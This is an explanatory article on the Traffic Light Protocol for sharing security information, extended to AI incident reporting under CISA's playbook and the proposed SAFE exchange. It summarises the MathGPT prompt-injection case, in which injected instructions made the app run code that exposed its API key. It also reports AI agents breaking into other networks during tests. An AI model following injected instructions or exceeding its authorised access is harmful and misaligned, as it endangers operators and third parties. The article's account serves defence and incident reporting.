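# The Traffic Light Protocol as a template for sharing AI incident information

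## What the Traffic Light Protocol is and how its labels work

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that people in computer security put on sensitive information to show who the recipient may share it with. The five labels range from TLP:RED, which means the recipient may not pass the information on, to TLP:CLEAR, which means they may share it with anyone. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association of teams that deal with computer break-ins, maintains the standard. Companies, government agencies and independent researchers use the labels in emails, reports, chat channels and meetings.

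A company that finds an intruder in its network usually learns things that others could use, such as the flaw the intruder exploited or the internet addresses behind the attack. But a warning reveals that the company had a break-in, may expose customers, and may reach the attacker if it becomes public. A company that cannot limit where its warning goes after the first recipient may well decide not to send it. Its own confidentiality markings are little help. Kopriva (2022) points out in *TLP 2.0 is here* that security teams around the world classify information under different schemes, so a sender would have to attach all of its rules to explain what a marking permits. With TLP, both sides already know the rules, so the sender only has to name the label.

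### From a British convention to a common standard

Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre (NISCC) established the protocol in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The early rules were designed for something like a meeting. Stikvoort's *ISTLP* (2009) adapted NISCC's practice for a network of accredited response teams. In this version, RED information was restricted to the participants in a given "Information Exchange", who had all signed up to the rules, and visiting speakers had to leave before anyone discussed it. An exchange could also take place by email, phone or fax.

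As more bodies adopted the colours, each wrote its own definitions, which caused trouble. In one small example, US-CERT, then the US government's computer emergency team, published its definitions in September 2011 and changed TLP:AMBER twice in 2014. On 17 September it widened the label to include "parties who need to know", and on 20 October it went back to members of the recipient's own organization, so the label allowed wider sharing for about a month (US-CERT, 2017). When TF-CSIRT, a European forum of response teams, endorsed FIRST's first common version, it said the new text addressed the problem of differing interpretations of the colours.

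FIRST published that text, version 1.0, on 31 August 2016, after a working group finished the draft in Seoul in June. Version 2.0 followed in August 2022, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adopted it on 1 November 2022 (CISA, 2022). The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) states that the US government recognizes FIRST as the authority on the standard and follows the labels on cybersecurity information that outsiders share voluntarily, unless law or existing policy conflicts.

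### The labels

Version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* lists four labels: TLP:RED, TLP:AMBER, TLP:GREEN and TLP:CLEAR. In practice a source can choose from five, because TLP:AMBER+STRICT is formally a form of TLP:AMBER.

TLP:RED information is for individual recipients only. They may not share it with anyone else, even a colleague or manager. If the source shares it at a meeting, the recipients are the people present. FIRST reserves the label for information that nobody can act on effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organizations involved.

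TLP:AMBER lets recipients share information within their organization and with its clients. A source that wants to exclude clients has to use TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which limits sharing to the organization. Under either label, recipients may share the information only with people who need it to protect the organization or, under plain TLP:AMBER, its clients, and to prevent further harm. A source should choose amber when the recipient will need other people's help to act on the information, but a leak beyond the organizations involved would endanger someone's privacy, reputation or operations.

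Under TLP:GREEN, recipients may share the information with peers and partner organizations within their community, but not through public channels. It suits information that would make the wider community more alert. TLP:CLEAR puts no limit on disclosure, though copyright and the source's ordinary rules for public release still apply. It is for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse.

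### Who counts as an organization, a client or a community

Much of the protocol's precision depends on three nouns, which FIRST defined for the first time in version 2.0.

FIRST defines an organization as a group with formal membership and common policies that its members must follow. It can be as broad as the whole membership of an information-sharing body, but rarely broader. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) shows that the boundary can be narrower in practice. In one of its cases, an employee of a multinational conglomerate who receives a TLP:AMBER+STRICT warning may not send it to the parent company or to a subsidiary without permission. In another, the managers of a formal sharing group who receive TLP:AMBER+STRICT information must ask before telling the group's members, although a reader could reasonably take those members for a single organization under FIRST's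 definition. A source that writes to such a group would do well to specify who counts as the organization.

An organization's clients are the people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from it. A security firm may pass a TLP:AMBER warning to the businesses it protects, but a business needs the source's agreement to pass one to the security firm it hires or to other suppliers, such as a payment processor or heating contractor. For response teams with national responsibility, FIRST also counts stakeholders and constituents as clients. CISA counts as its own clients only those that have a legal agreement with it.

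A community is a looser group with common goals, practices and informal trust. It can include every cybersecurity practitioner in a country, region or industry. If the source of a TLP:GREEN message doesn't specify a community, recipients should assume what FIRST calls the "cybersecurity/defense community". CISA's wording, "cybersecurity/cyber defense", makes it clearer that this means people who defend computers. Because this default is so broad, CISA advises sources who want a smaller audience to define it in the message.

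### Marking information and asking to share it further

CISA suggests that a source first decide who should have the information, then choose the label that fits. In an email or chat message, the label and any extra restrictions must come directly before the information they cover, and the label should also appear in the email's subject line. If only part of a message is sensitive, the source marks where that part ends. A document must have the label in the header and footer of every page, preferably on the right and in type of at least 12 points. The labels contain no spaces and stay in English even in text written in another language. FIRST lets the designers of automated exchanges decide how their systems handle the labels, as long as the result complies with the standard.

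CISA adds its own rule for speech. If a speaker gives no label, listeners should treat what they hear as TLP:CLEAR, which means they can share it freely even if the speaker just forgot the label. Conference organizers can set a different default in the programme.

The source can add restrictions to any label, and recipients must follow them. CISA calls these caveats, and a caveat can also allow wider sharing than the label alone permits. In one CISA example, the recipient may share the information with its parent organization, which may not inform any other part of the group without explicit permission.

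FIRST also makes the source responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the labels and can follow them. Sources can easily overlook this duty because a label looks like an instruction to the recipient alone. If a source sends a TLP:AMBER file to someone who has never heard of the protocol, the source is at fault.

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows needs explicit permission from the source. CISA says the recipient can ask each time, request a caveat that names the additional readers, or make a standing agreement with the source about who will regularly see its information. People who received the same information from the source may discuss it with one another whatever the label.

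### An intrusion, label by label

Suppose a freight company discovers an intruder in its booking system. The intruder stole an employee's password and then exploited a flaw in the company's remote-access software. A manufacturer that ships goods with the company runs the same software, so the freight company emails an analyst on the manufacturer's security team. The email describes the flaw, lists the internet addresses the intruder used and names the employee.

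Whom may the analyst tell, without going back to the freight company?

| Who would like to know | TLP:RED | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | TLP:AMBER | TLP:GREEN | TLP:CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's own administrators, who must fix the software | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A subsidiary whose network the manufacturer's team protects | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An outside security firm that the manufacturer hires | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
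| Security teams at rival manufacturers | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A journalist | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Labeling the whole email TLP:RED would be a poor choice for this warning, because the analyst could not share it with the administrators who would repair the flaw. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would let the administrators start the repair while keeping the information inside the manufacturer.

With plain TLP:AMBER, the analyst may also alert the subsidiary, which is a client because the manufacturer's team provides its security. CISA tells such recipients to change the marking to TLP:AMBER+STRICT before they pass the warning on. Otherwise the subsidiary could send it to its own clients, who could send it to theirs, until TLP:AMBER was no different from TLP:GREEN. FIRST's standard does not include this instruction, so a source cannot assume that every recipient will re-mark the message.

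A well-meaning recipient is most likely to break the rules by sharing the warning with its outside security firm. That firm may be the one that would search the manufacturer's network for the same intruder, but the manufacturer is still not allowed to send it an amber warning, because the firm is a supplier and might tell its other customers. The analyst has to ask the freight company for permission. The freight company could then reply with a caveat, much like a model one from CISA, that lets the manufacturer share the warning with any company that provides it with cyber services but bars that company from using it for its other clients.

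Under TLP:GREEN, the analyst could share the warning with the security teams of rival manufacturers and post it to a members-only industry mailing list, but not to a public blog. The analyst could discuss it with the journalist only under TLP:CLEAR.

The freight company can label each part of its warning separately. It could mark the flaw and the internet addresses TLP:GREEN, because they help any defender and reveal little about the victim. It could mark the account of what the intruder took TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and send the employee's name separately as TLP:RED, if the analyst needs it at all. A source that divides a warning this way gets the useful part to more people than if it put one cautious label on the whole email.

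### What changed from version 1.0, and since

The first changes users noticed in TLP 2.0 were that TLP:WHITE became TLP:CLEAR and that TLP:AMBER+STRICT was added. Millar, a co-chair of the FIRST group that maintains the protocol, explains both in *On Nov. 1, CISA Upgrades to Traffic Light Protocol 2.0*. The group wanted a name that was more inclusive than "white" and had a better connotation, since most English speakers know what it means to clear something for publication. Many people in the industry were already adding a caveat like "+STRICT", and FIRST made it official.

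The old amber label was inconsistent. In version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the headline definition of TLP:AMBER confined information to the participants' organizations, but the explanation below it also let recipients tell clients and customers who needed to protect themselves. Someone who remembered only the headline would have followed a stricter rule than someone who read both. Kopriva's one-line summary of the old label leaves out the clients. Version 2.0 has a separate label for each reading.

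Other edits changed the rules for using the labels without renaming them. Version 1.0 did not define "organization", "community" or "clients", and it also mentioned "customers". A business that only bought the manufacturer's goods might once have qualified for an amber warning as a customer in need of protection. The new definition of "clients" excludes it because it receives no security services. TLP:RED used to cover everyone in a specific exchange, meeting or conversation, and version 1.0 advised sharing such information in person or by word of mouth in most circumstances. FIRST now refers to individual recipients and has dropped that advice. The source's right to add restrictions used to appear only under TLP:AMBER but now applies to every label.

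People could adopt the new version faster than automated systems could. According to FIRST, version 2.0 replaced version 1.0 as of 1 January 2023, but CISA kept its automated feed of threat data on the older version. Millar expected the feed to switch in March 2023, and CISA later gave the date as October 2024. In the meantime, a recipient could get TLP:WHITE from the agency's feed and TLP:CLEAR from its staff.

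Version 2.0 is still the current standard in late 2026, and its 2022 definitions are unchanged. In its newsletter for July to September 2026, FIRST (2026) announced a set of optional "TLP Use Cases", with further guidelines and examples for defenders and incident responders in different situations.

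## What a label does not control

The manufacturer's analyst can tell from the TLP:AMBER label on the freight company's warning which colleagues may read it. The label doesn't cover whether the manufacturer should block the internet addresses the intruder used, which would protect the manufacturer but might also show the intruder that someone has noticed. It also doesn't cover how to store the warning, when the restriction ends or what happens if a colleague forwards the email to a journalist.

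FIRST states that TLP was not meant to handle licensing terms, encryption or other rules for handling information, and that it optimized the protocol for easy adoption and for sharing between people. The standard sets no penalties, and its labels do not expire, so an email marked TLP:AMBER in 2022 is still TLP:AMBER today unless the source has relaxed it. *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018), a contributor's post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, argues that TLP really only addresses the question "Who may I share this with?", and without much nuance.

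### Rules for using the information

The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) covers the analyst's question about blocking. It first appeared in 2016 in MISP, a platform security teams use to exchange data about attacks. PAP borrows TLP's colours, but its labels limit how visible recipients' actions may be to the attacker. ANSSI (2022), France's national cybersecurity agency, puts both TLP and PAP labels on the operational information it shares. The table shows how ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions* applies PAP to some common actions.

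| Action | PAP:RED | PAP:AMBER | PAP:GREEN | PAP:CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search an offline copy of a public database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search the organization's live systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look the information up online | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Submit it to an online analysis service such as VirusTotal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Block the attacker's address at the firewall | No | No | Yes | Yes |

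PAP:GREEN rules out intrusive contact with the attacker's systems, while under PAP:CLEAR the only limits are the law and any licence terms.

If the freight company wanted to watch the intruder for another week, it could mark its warning TLP:AMBER and PAP:AMBER. The manufacturer could then search its systems for the addresses but could not block them. It would be accepting some risk to its network to help the freight company's investigation, and neither label requires the freight company to say when the week is over.

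ANSSI uses eight of the sixteen possible pairs of TLP and PAP colours. It never combines TLP:CLEAR with PAP:RED, for example, presumably because an attacker can read anything that is public. For the more sensitive pairs, ANSSI recommends extra storage measures, such as controlling access to saved copies and logging who opens them. Recipients should archive information they no longer use, though they may delete it once it is out of date and must destroy it if ANSSI asks.

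FIRST has a more ambitious companion to TLP, the Information Exchange Policy (IEP). *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019) makes the TLP colour one entry on a longer form. The provider also states whether recipients must encrypt the information when they pass it on, and whether they may notify victims, name the provider or resell the data. Another entry sets the permitted actions on a scale from none to any, including actions the attacker can see.

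An IEP can also carry a start date and an end date. A provider can attach one policy that keeps information confidential until a given day and another that permits sharing afterwards. If the two periods overlap by mistake, a default policy applies during the overlap, and it is about as strict as the framework allows. It sets the label to TLP:RED, requires encryption, and prohibits notifying victims or taking any action visible outside the recipient's network. An error in a date could therefore keep a warning from the people who need it.

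The longer form still has gaps. It lets a provider require encryption in transit but has no entry for encryption in storage. It uses the TLP labels from before 2022, so it includes TLP:WHITE but not TLP:AMBER+STRICT. It also contradicts itself about who may see information when a provider chooses TLP:RED but lets recipients notify victims. The summary limits the information to the original recipient and the victim's organization, but the explanation below it also allows the recipient's colleagues to see it. The old TLP:AMBER definition had a similar contradiction.

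### Labels that software can read

Security teams exchange much of their data automatically, so their software has to recognize the labels too. In MISP, a label is a short tag such as "tlp:amber". IETF's *MISP taxonomy format* (2025) lists filtering and triggering actions among the uses of such tags, so an administrator could set a server to withhold amber records from an outside partner.

STIX, a common format for describing attacks and attackers, attaches "markings" to each record. OASIS's *Using granular markings* describes a fictional bank that puts different TLP labels on different parts of one record, much as the freight company could divide its email. But the core of STIX 2.1 did not include the new TLP labels. In October 2022, Piazza's *Proposed STIX extension for TLP 2.0* put forward an add-on that MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, had developed at CISA's request. Kamienski's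 *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition* added PAP the same way a month later.

Labels can get lost between two systems. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Data Markings*, the manual for a commercial threat-intelligence product, warns that the product applies the correct TLP label only if the sender includes the label's full definition with the data, because the product does not look up a bare reference. Kamienski tells users of the PAP add-on that they generally don't need to send the definitions, because receiving software should already have them. A sender who did the same with TLP could unintentionally deliver a record to EclecticIQ's product without a working label.

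### Legal standing

TLP is a convention. If a recipient breaks it, the source can complain and stop sending information, and a sharing group can expel the offender. These penalties are serious for a security team that depends on other people's warnings, but they do little to deter someone who expects no further information. To go to court, the source would usually need some other basis, such as a contract that obliges the recipient to follow the labels. ANSSI, for example, allows a recipient to pass its TLP:AMBER information to a critical supplier only if a contract commits both the recipient and the supplier to ANSSI's limits.

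A label also does not make anything an official secret. FIRST says TLP is "not a formal classification scheme", and ANSSI tells recipients that TLP markings do not replace those such as Restricted, Secret or Top Secret, which have their own rules in national law. If the law requires an agency to classify a document, the agency must do so even if it is already marked TLP:RED.

The labels are also not intended to affect freedom-of-information laws. A company that sends a TLP:AMBER report to a public agency is asking the agency to keep it confidential. If a journalist requests the report, the agency needs a legal exemption to withhold it, and the label is not one. A company worried about this can check what protection the law gives before sending the report.

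### Whether recipients keep to the labels

Compliance is hard to measure when the organizations that use TLP disagree about what the labels permit. FIRST limits TLP:RED to individual recipients. ANSSI lets a recipient share its TLP:RED information with colleagues who need it and with contractors who work inside the organization. ANSSI also reads TLP:AMBER more broadly, to include outside contractors. The manufacturer could therefore send a TLP:AMBER warning from ANSSI to the security firm it hires, but under FIRST's definition it would need the source's permission.

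ANSSI applies these readings only to information it produces and follows FIRST's definitions for information from others. A French company therefore has to check who sent a warning to know what its colour means. An outsider who counted violations without checking the sender would get the number wrong.

These disagreements, like US-CERT's changes to the amber label in 2014, show that the written rules vary, but not how often recipients leak labelled information or sources label it too strictly. Leaks would be hard to count because a source may never learn that someone forwarded its email privately. Overly strict labelling would be even harder to detect, because the evidence would be that someone never received a warning they needed.

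### The PHP leak of October 2026

Confidentiality can fail even when everyone has a strong reason to stay quiet, as it did recently with a security flaw in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known. The flaw could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported the same underlying flaw on 11 August.

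The PHP project publishes source code, but most people get the finished software from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat. The developers therefore gave distributors the fix early, under an embargo, so users could update as soon as the flaws became public. Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation, said close to 100 vendors were taking part.

The arrangement held until two days before the planned release. On 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News posted the identifiers of two critical PHP flaws and the versions affected (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The user had heard about the flaws from a contact, but the information came without its restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes an apology in which the user said they had not known about any embargo.

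The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software builds, had already published fixed versions at 07:41 that morning. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild and that the disclosure guidelines allowed early release in that case. Adermann replied that people had only been probing for the flaw and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard told the group. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with the foundation, arguing that an embargo that ends at the first probe is worthless because someone is always probing.

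*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, so the early forum post three days later cannot have caused them. But a fix also reveals information about the flaw. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation, says in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) that people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before. Anyone who did so that morning had more than six hours before the coordinated release.

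Neither of Barnes's accounts mentions TLP. Both describe an embargo, which is a promise of silence until a set time, so the episode is poor evidence about whether people obey TLP labels. It is more useful for showing what a label would have left unsettled. Chainguard had received the details legitimately, and the dispute was over what it did with them and who could decide that the embargo had ended. An IEP could have stated the end date, but it has no entry for who may end the embargo early.

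A TLP label restricts what a recipient does with the source's information, but the standard has no rule for what the recipient then discovers alone. According to Lorenc's timeline, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and the company found the flaw itself that night using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. A source that keeps its technical details at TLP:RED may therefore still reveal enough for a recipient to find the flaw, just by hinting at where to look.

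### AI tools as recipients

If the analyst pastes the freight company's TLP:AMBER email into a chatbot to get a summary, then on a literal reading of FIRST's standard, the manufacturer has disclosed it to a third party. The standard does not mention AI tools, but the company that runs the chatbot is a supplier, neither part of the manufacturer nor one of its clients. The analyst therefore needs the freight company's permission, just as with an outside security firm.

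Official advice on public chatbots supports the same point, though it wasn't written with TLP in mind. *ChatGPT and large language models*, written by David C and Paul J for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in March 2023, warns that the provider can see what users type, stores it and may let staff or contractors read it. It advises people to keep sensitive information out of public models. Guidance for the English judiciary from October 2025 goes further, telling judges to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as "published to all the world" (reported in DLA Piper, 2026).

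Many organizations keep their email on a cloud company's servers, and few people would say that they breach TLP:AMBER whenever an amber message arrives. One could reasonably argue that an AI service under a similar contract is no different. Compare the Cloud notes that OpenAI does not train on its business customers' data by default. That removes one worry, but TLP is about who receives the information, and a provider's employees can read a prompt that never enters a training set. David C and Paul J suggest a better test for private services, which is to find out when the provider's staff can view queries and whether researchers or partners get the data.

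ANSSI's rules for other online services are the nearest official comparison. They allow real-time detection with TLP:AMBER, PAP:AMBER information on a cloud service if the contract gives the customer exclusive control of its data. They forbid sending PAP:AMBER information to an online analysis site that may share it. A consumer chatbot seems more like the analysis site, while an AI service with strict contractual limits seems more like the cloud service. The comparison is limited because ANSSI lets outside contractors see its amber information and FIRST does not.

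A recipient should therefore keep TLP:AMBER text out of consumer chatbots. Using a contracted service is defensible if the provider can neither read nor reuse the text, but the standard does not clearly permit it, and it is harder to defend for TLP:RED text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *artificial intelligence sensitive information disclosure* tells staff not to paste confidential documents into AI tools unless their organization approves and has safeguards. That approval may not be enough for labelled information, since only the source can permit wider sharing.

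Running a model on the manufacturer's own computers keeps the information from an outside provider, but it can still lead to a breach of the amber rule inside the company. The Isle of Man agency describes an "ask our documents" tool that, with weak access controls, gives an employee more information than the question required. If such a tool could search the analyst's mailbox, it might show the freight company's warning to colleagues who don't need to know about it. A source can add a caveat to the label that names the AI tools recipients may use, or prohibits their use.

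## Using the protocol for AI security incidents

The US government already uses TLP for reports of attacks on AI systems. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) invites companies that develop, provide or adopt AI to share security information with the agency and its partners. They share it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which CISA runs with companies and other governments. The TLP label on a report limits who CISA may share it with.

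CISA developed the playbook partly through two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants discussed how they would handle an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted the first in Reston, Virginia, in June. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second, about an incident in the financial sector, in San Francisco in September. About 150 people from US agencies, companies and foreign governments took part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that contributed to the playbook, so some of the companies that would have to send the reports had a say in the form's questions. But the exercises could not show whether a company will report a real incident, because companies don't risk losing customers by reporting an invented one.

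### From a report to a warning

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The definition also covers other systems that the AI system enables or creates, and information stored on any of them. Stealing a developer's model or secretly altering its training data would count.

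After an AI security incident, a company chooses a TLP label and emails its report to the JCDC. It can also use CISA's encrypted web form, though CISA asks JCDC partners who do so to alert a representative by email. CISA checks the report, combines it with information from others, removes details that identify the victim and adds context. It may then share the result, as far as the label allows, with industry, other federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign partners.

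Removing the victim's name probably protects an AI developer less than it would protect the freight company, because only a handful of companies run the most advanced AI models, while thousands run booking systems. The checklist for reports includes the model's name, version, architecture and source, and any of these could identify the developer to a competitor. A developer that wants to stay anonymous would have to leave some of these details out or choose a stricter label.

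The label also doesn't determine how a company should send the information. CISA wants companies to use its vulnerability-reporting page to send working demonstrations of attacks that are not yet public, because these are sensitive. A TLP:RED label on an ordinary email would not be a substitute, since TLP has no rules for encryption.

### The MathGPT example

The playbook's worked example is an attack on MathGPT, a public web application that answered maths questions. The application sent each question to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which wrote a short program to calculate the answer. MathGPT then ran the program on its own server.

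In January 2023 a user gave MathGPT instructions that had nothing to do with maths. GPT-3 turned them into code, and MathGPT ran it. The user obtained the application's secret key for GPT-3, which anyone holding it could have used to exhaust the application's GPT-3 budget. The user also found that a program that never finished could bring the application down. The user told the operators, who replaced the key and began filtering some prompts. ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case.

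Much of the checklist would be familiar to the freight company, including the questions about how the victim detected the attack, which systems it affected and what the victim has repaired. Other questions are specific to AI. CISA asks which outside systems the model may have had direct access to, and asks for the attacker's prompt and the response that shows it worked. In MathGPT's case, other developers would learn from these answers that the fault lay in running the model's code on a server that also held the key. They would not know what to fix if the report gave only "prompt injection", the general name for attacks that slip instructions into a model's input.

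The playbook marks the example TLP:GREEN, so a recipient could warn other developers whose products run code written by a model, but not the general public. The label is only an illustration here, because the attack was already public and anyone can download the playbook.

TLP:GREEN would be reasonable for a new attack of the same kind, but it would have two drawbacks. People who run small AI applications may not belong to any security community, so the warning might not reach those who most need it. And because the prompt is the attack, anyone who receives it can try it on a similar product without special skill. A source could address both problems by labelling parts of the report separately. The advice not to run a model's code next to secret keys could be TLP:CLEAR. The exact prompt could stay TLP:AMBER until the affected products had a fix, and the report should leave out the stolen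 key.

### Questions the color does not answer

The playbook's checklist also includes questions about foreign partners, other agencies and attribution. These questions are needed even when a report has a label, because TLP leaves all three unclear.

If a developer sends CISA a TLP:AMBER report, CISA may share it within its organization, but FIRST's definition does not specify whether that means the agency, the Department of Homeland Security above it or the whole federal government. CISA may also share the report with its clients, so legal agreements the developer has never seen could determine whether the FBI or Britain's cybersecurity agency may see it. The default community for TLP:GREEN is not limited to one country, so a developer that wants to keep a report within the United States has to say so.

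A company may want others to have the facts without knowing who supplied them. A TLP label limits the audience but does not cover whether CISA may name the source to that audience. The longer Information Exchange Policy form has an entry for this, while a TLP user has to add a caveat. The developer could write, for example, "TLP:AMBER, may also go to the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, without our name". This short addition would save CISA from having to ask during an emergency.

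### Safety problems fall outside the playbook

CISA's playbook excludes AI safety issues, such as risks to human life, health, property and the environment, as well as fairness and ethics issues. CISA tells companies to handle these through their own procedures.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot starts recommending dangerous doses of a drug. If an intruder altered the chatbot, this is an AI cybersecurity incident and the hospital can use the playbook. If the error arose without an attack, it is a safety problem that the playbook does not cover, although the patients are in the same danger. The hospital may not know the cause when it first notices the doses. It would make sense to report a suspected attack early, since the checklist allows unconfirmed information.

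The playbook's definition is harder to apply when an AI agent breaks into another company's network, as several did during tests in 2026. The victim can report the break-in to CISA as an ordinary intrusion. But nobody has attacked the developer's AI system, and the victim's network isn't obviously a system that the AI "enables or creates". On a narrow reading of the definition, the developer has no AI cybersecurity incident to report, even though it has the best record of what happened.

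### Legal protection that may expire on 11 December

A company's lawyers may care more about the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 than about the TLP label. According to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, information that a company shares under the act is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators may not use it for enforcement. Sharing it does not waive legal privilege, and companies that use the official channel are also protected from liability. An agency would need a legal exemption to refuse a journalist's request for a TLP:AMBER report, and the act provides one.

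These protections apply only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The first term covers information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw, a way to exploit it or the harm an attack caused. The second covers ways to detect, prevent or reduce a threat. In the MathGPT case, the prompt that exposed the key would probably be an indicator, and the filter that blocked such prompts would probably be a defensive measure.

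A developer's finding that its model gives dangerous medical advice, with no attacker or security flaw involved, would probably be neither. The act also excludes actions that do nothing wrong except break a consumer product's terms of service. If a customer talks a chatbot into writing something its developer prohibits, that may therefore fall outside the act, but using the same trick to steal a key would not. A developer can label all of these reports TLP:RED, but the label does not change which of them the act covers.

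The act is in force in early December 2026 under a stopgap that expires on 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses, with two lapses so far (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The previous renewal, signed on 3 February, lasted until 30 September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026).

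A longer renewal depends on the annual defense bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long extension only with new limits on CISA, an agency whose past work he says threatened free speech. Thirty-five business groups wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November to ask for the ten-year extension. They argued that AI has shortened the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack, so defenders have to share information faster.

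A lapse does not affect TLP, but it may stop companies from sending reports. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security firm Suzu Labs, as saying that some organizations paused their sharing programs entirely during the 2025 lapse, until they knew the protections were back. The remark includes no names or numbers, but it is plausible, because a lawyer who cannot say whether a report will have legal protection next week has a good reason to delay it.

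The playbook itself has no end date, but it is hard to tell how much companies use it because the reports are mostly confidential. The best public evidence is indirect: the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (August 2026) said there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for confidentially sharing AI failures. The foundation was introducing a rival proposal, so it had an interest in describing a gap. Even so, companies as large as Cisco and Nvidia thought it worth drafting something new nineteen months after CISA published the playbook.

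### A dedicated center for AI

One proposed successor is an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. Banking, health care and other sectors already have ISACs, where members exchange security warnings. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead such a center for AI, which would share warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure.

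Some people who work on AI security support the idea. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and leaders from government, industry and civil society. The participants ranked "information and incident sharing" sixth for cost-effectiveness and second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The priority calls for dedicated, trusted systems that connect AI developers, the rest of industry and government, which suggests that the participants did not think existing channels were enough.

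The ranking comes from a small, selected group, so it reflects what some well-placed people want and doesn't measure how well a center would work. Several of the paper's contributors also work for companies that sell AI security services. That is a bigger concern for other items on the list, such as security testing and audits, which the paper's disclosure statement links directly to one company's business.

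A center that used TLP would need to decide who counts as part of its organization before it received its first serious report. If the organization included all of the center's members, a developer's TLP:AMBER+STRICT report could go to all of its competitors. Asking the source first, as CISA advises, would protect the developer but could delay a warning by days. It might be better for developers to agree in advance that the center may share technical details immediately but must ask before sharing anything else.

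### SAFE and its deadlines

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, which the alliance published for comment on 4 August 2026. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

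SAFE would clearly cover the runaway agent that fits the playbook poorly. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorized. A developer would still have to report an incident if its model treated the situation as a simulation, since the draft says "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Members would also keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions and the credentials it used.

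The draft's time limits differ from anything in TLP. The labels in the last column of this table are examples of what might suit each step.

| Step | Time limit in the draft | A suitable TLP label |
|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organizations | As soon as possible, and within 72 hours for customers whose data may have been exposed | TLP:AMBER |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | TLP:AMBER+STRICT, with a caveat on who at SAFE may read it |
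| Publish preliminary facts | 30 days, when appropriate | TLP:CLEAR |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | TLP:CLEAR if the update is public |

The 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which also reports that the 30-day publication is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. A member with a police investigation under way could presumably publish later.

TLP limits who may receive information, while SAFE would require members to tell certain people by a deadline. The two could conflict because a TLP label never expires. Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into a freight company's booking system during a test, and the company sends the developer a list of the files the agent opened, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. The developer can report its own records to SAFE within four business days because it is the source of that information, but it needs the freight company's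 permission to include the list. The label still applies on day 30, when the developer must publish, so the developer must leave the list out if the freight company has not agreed.

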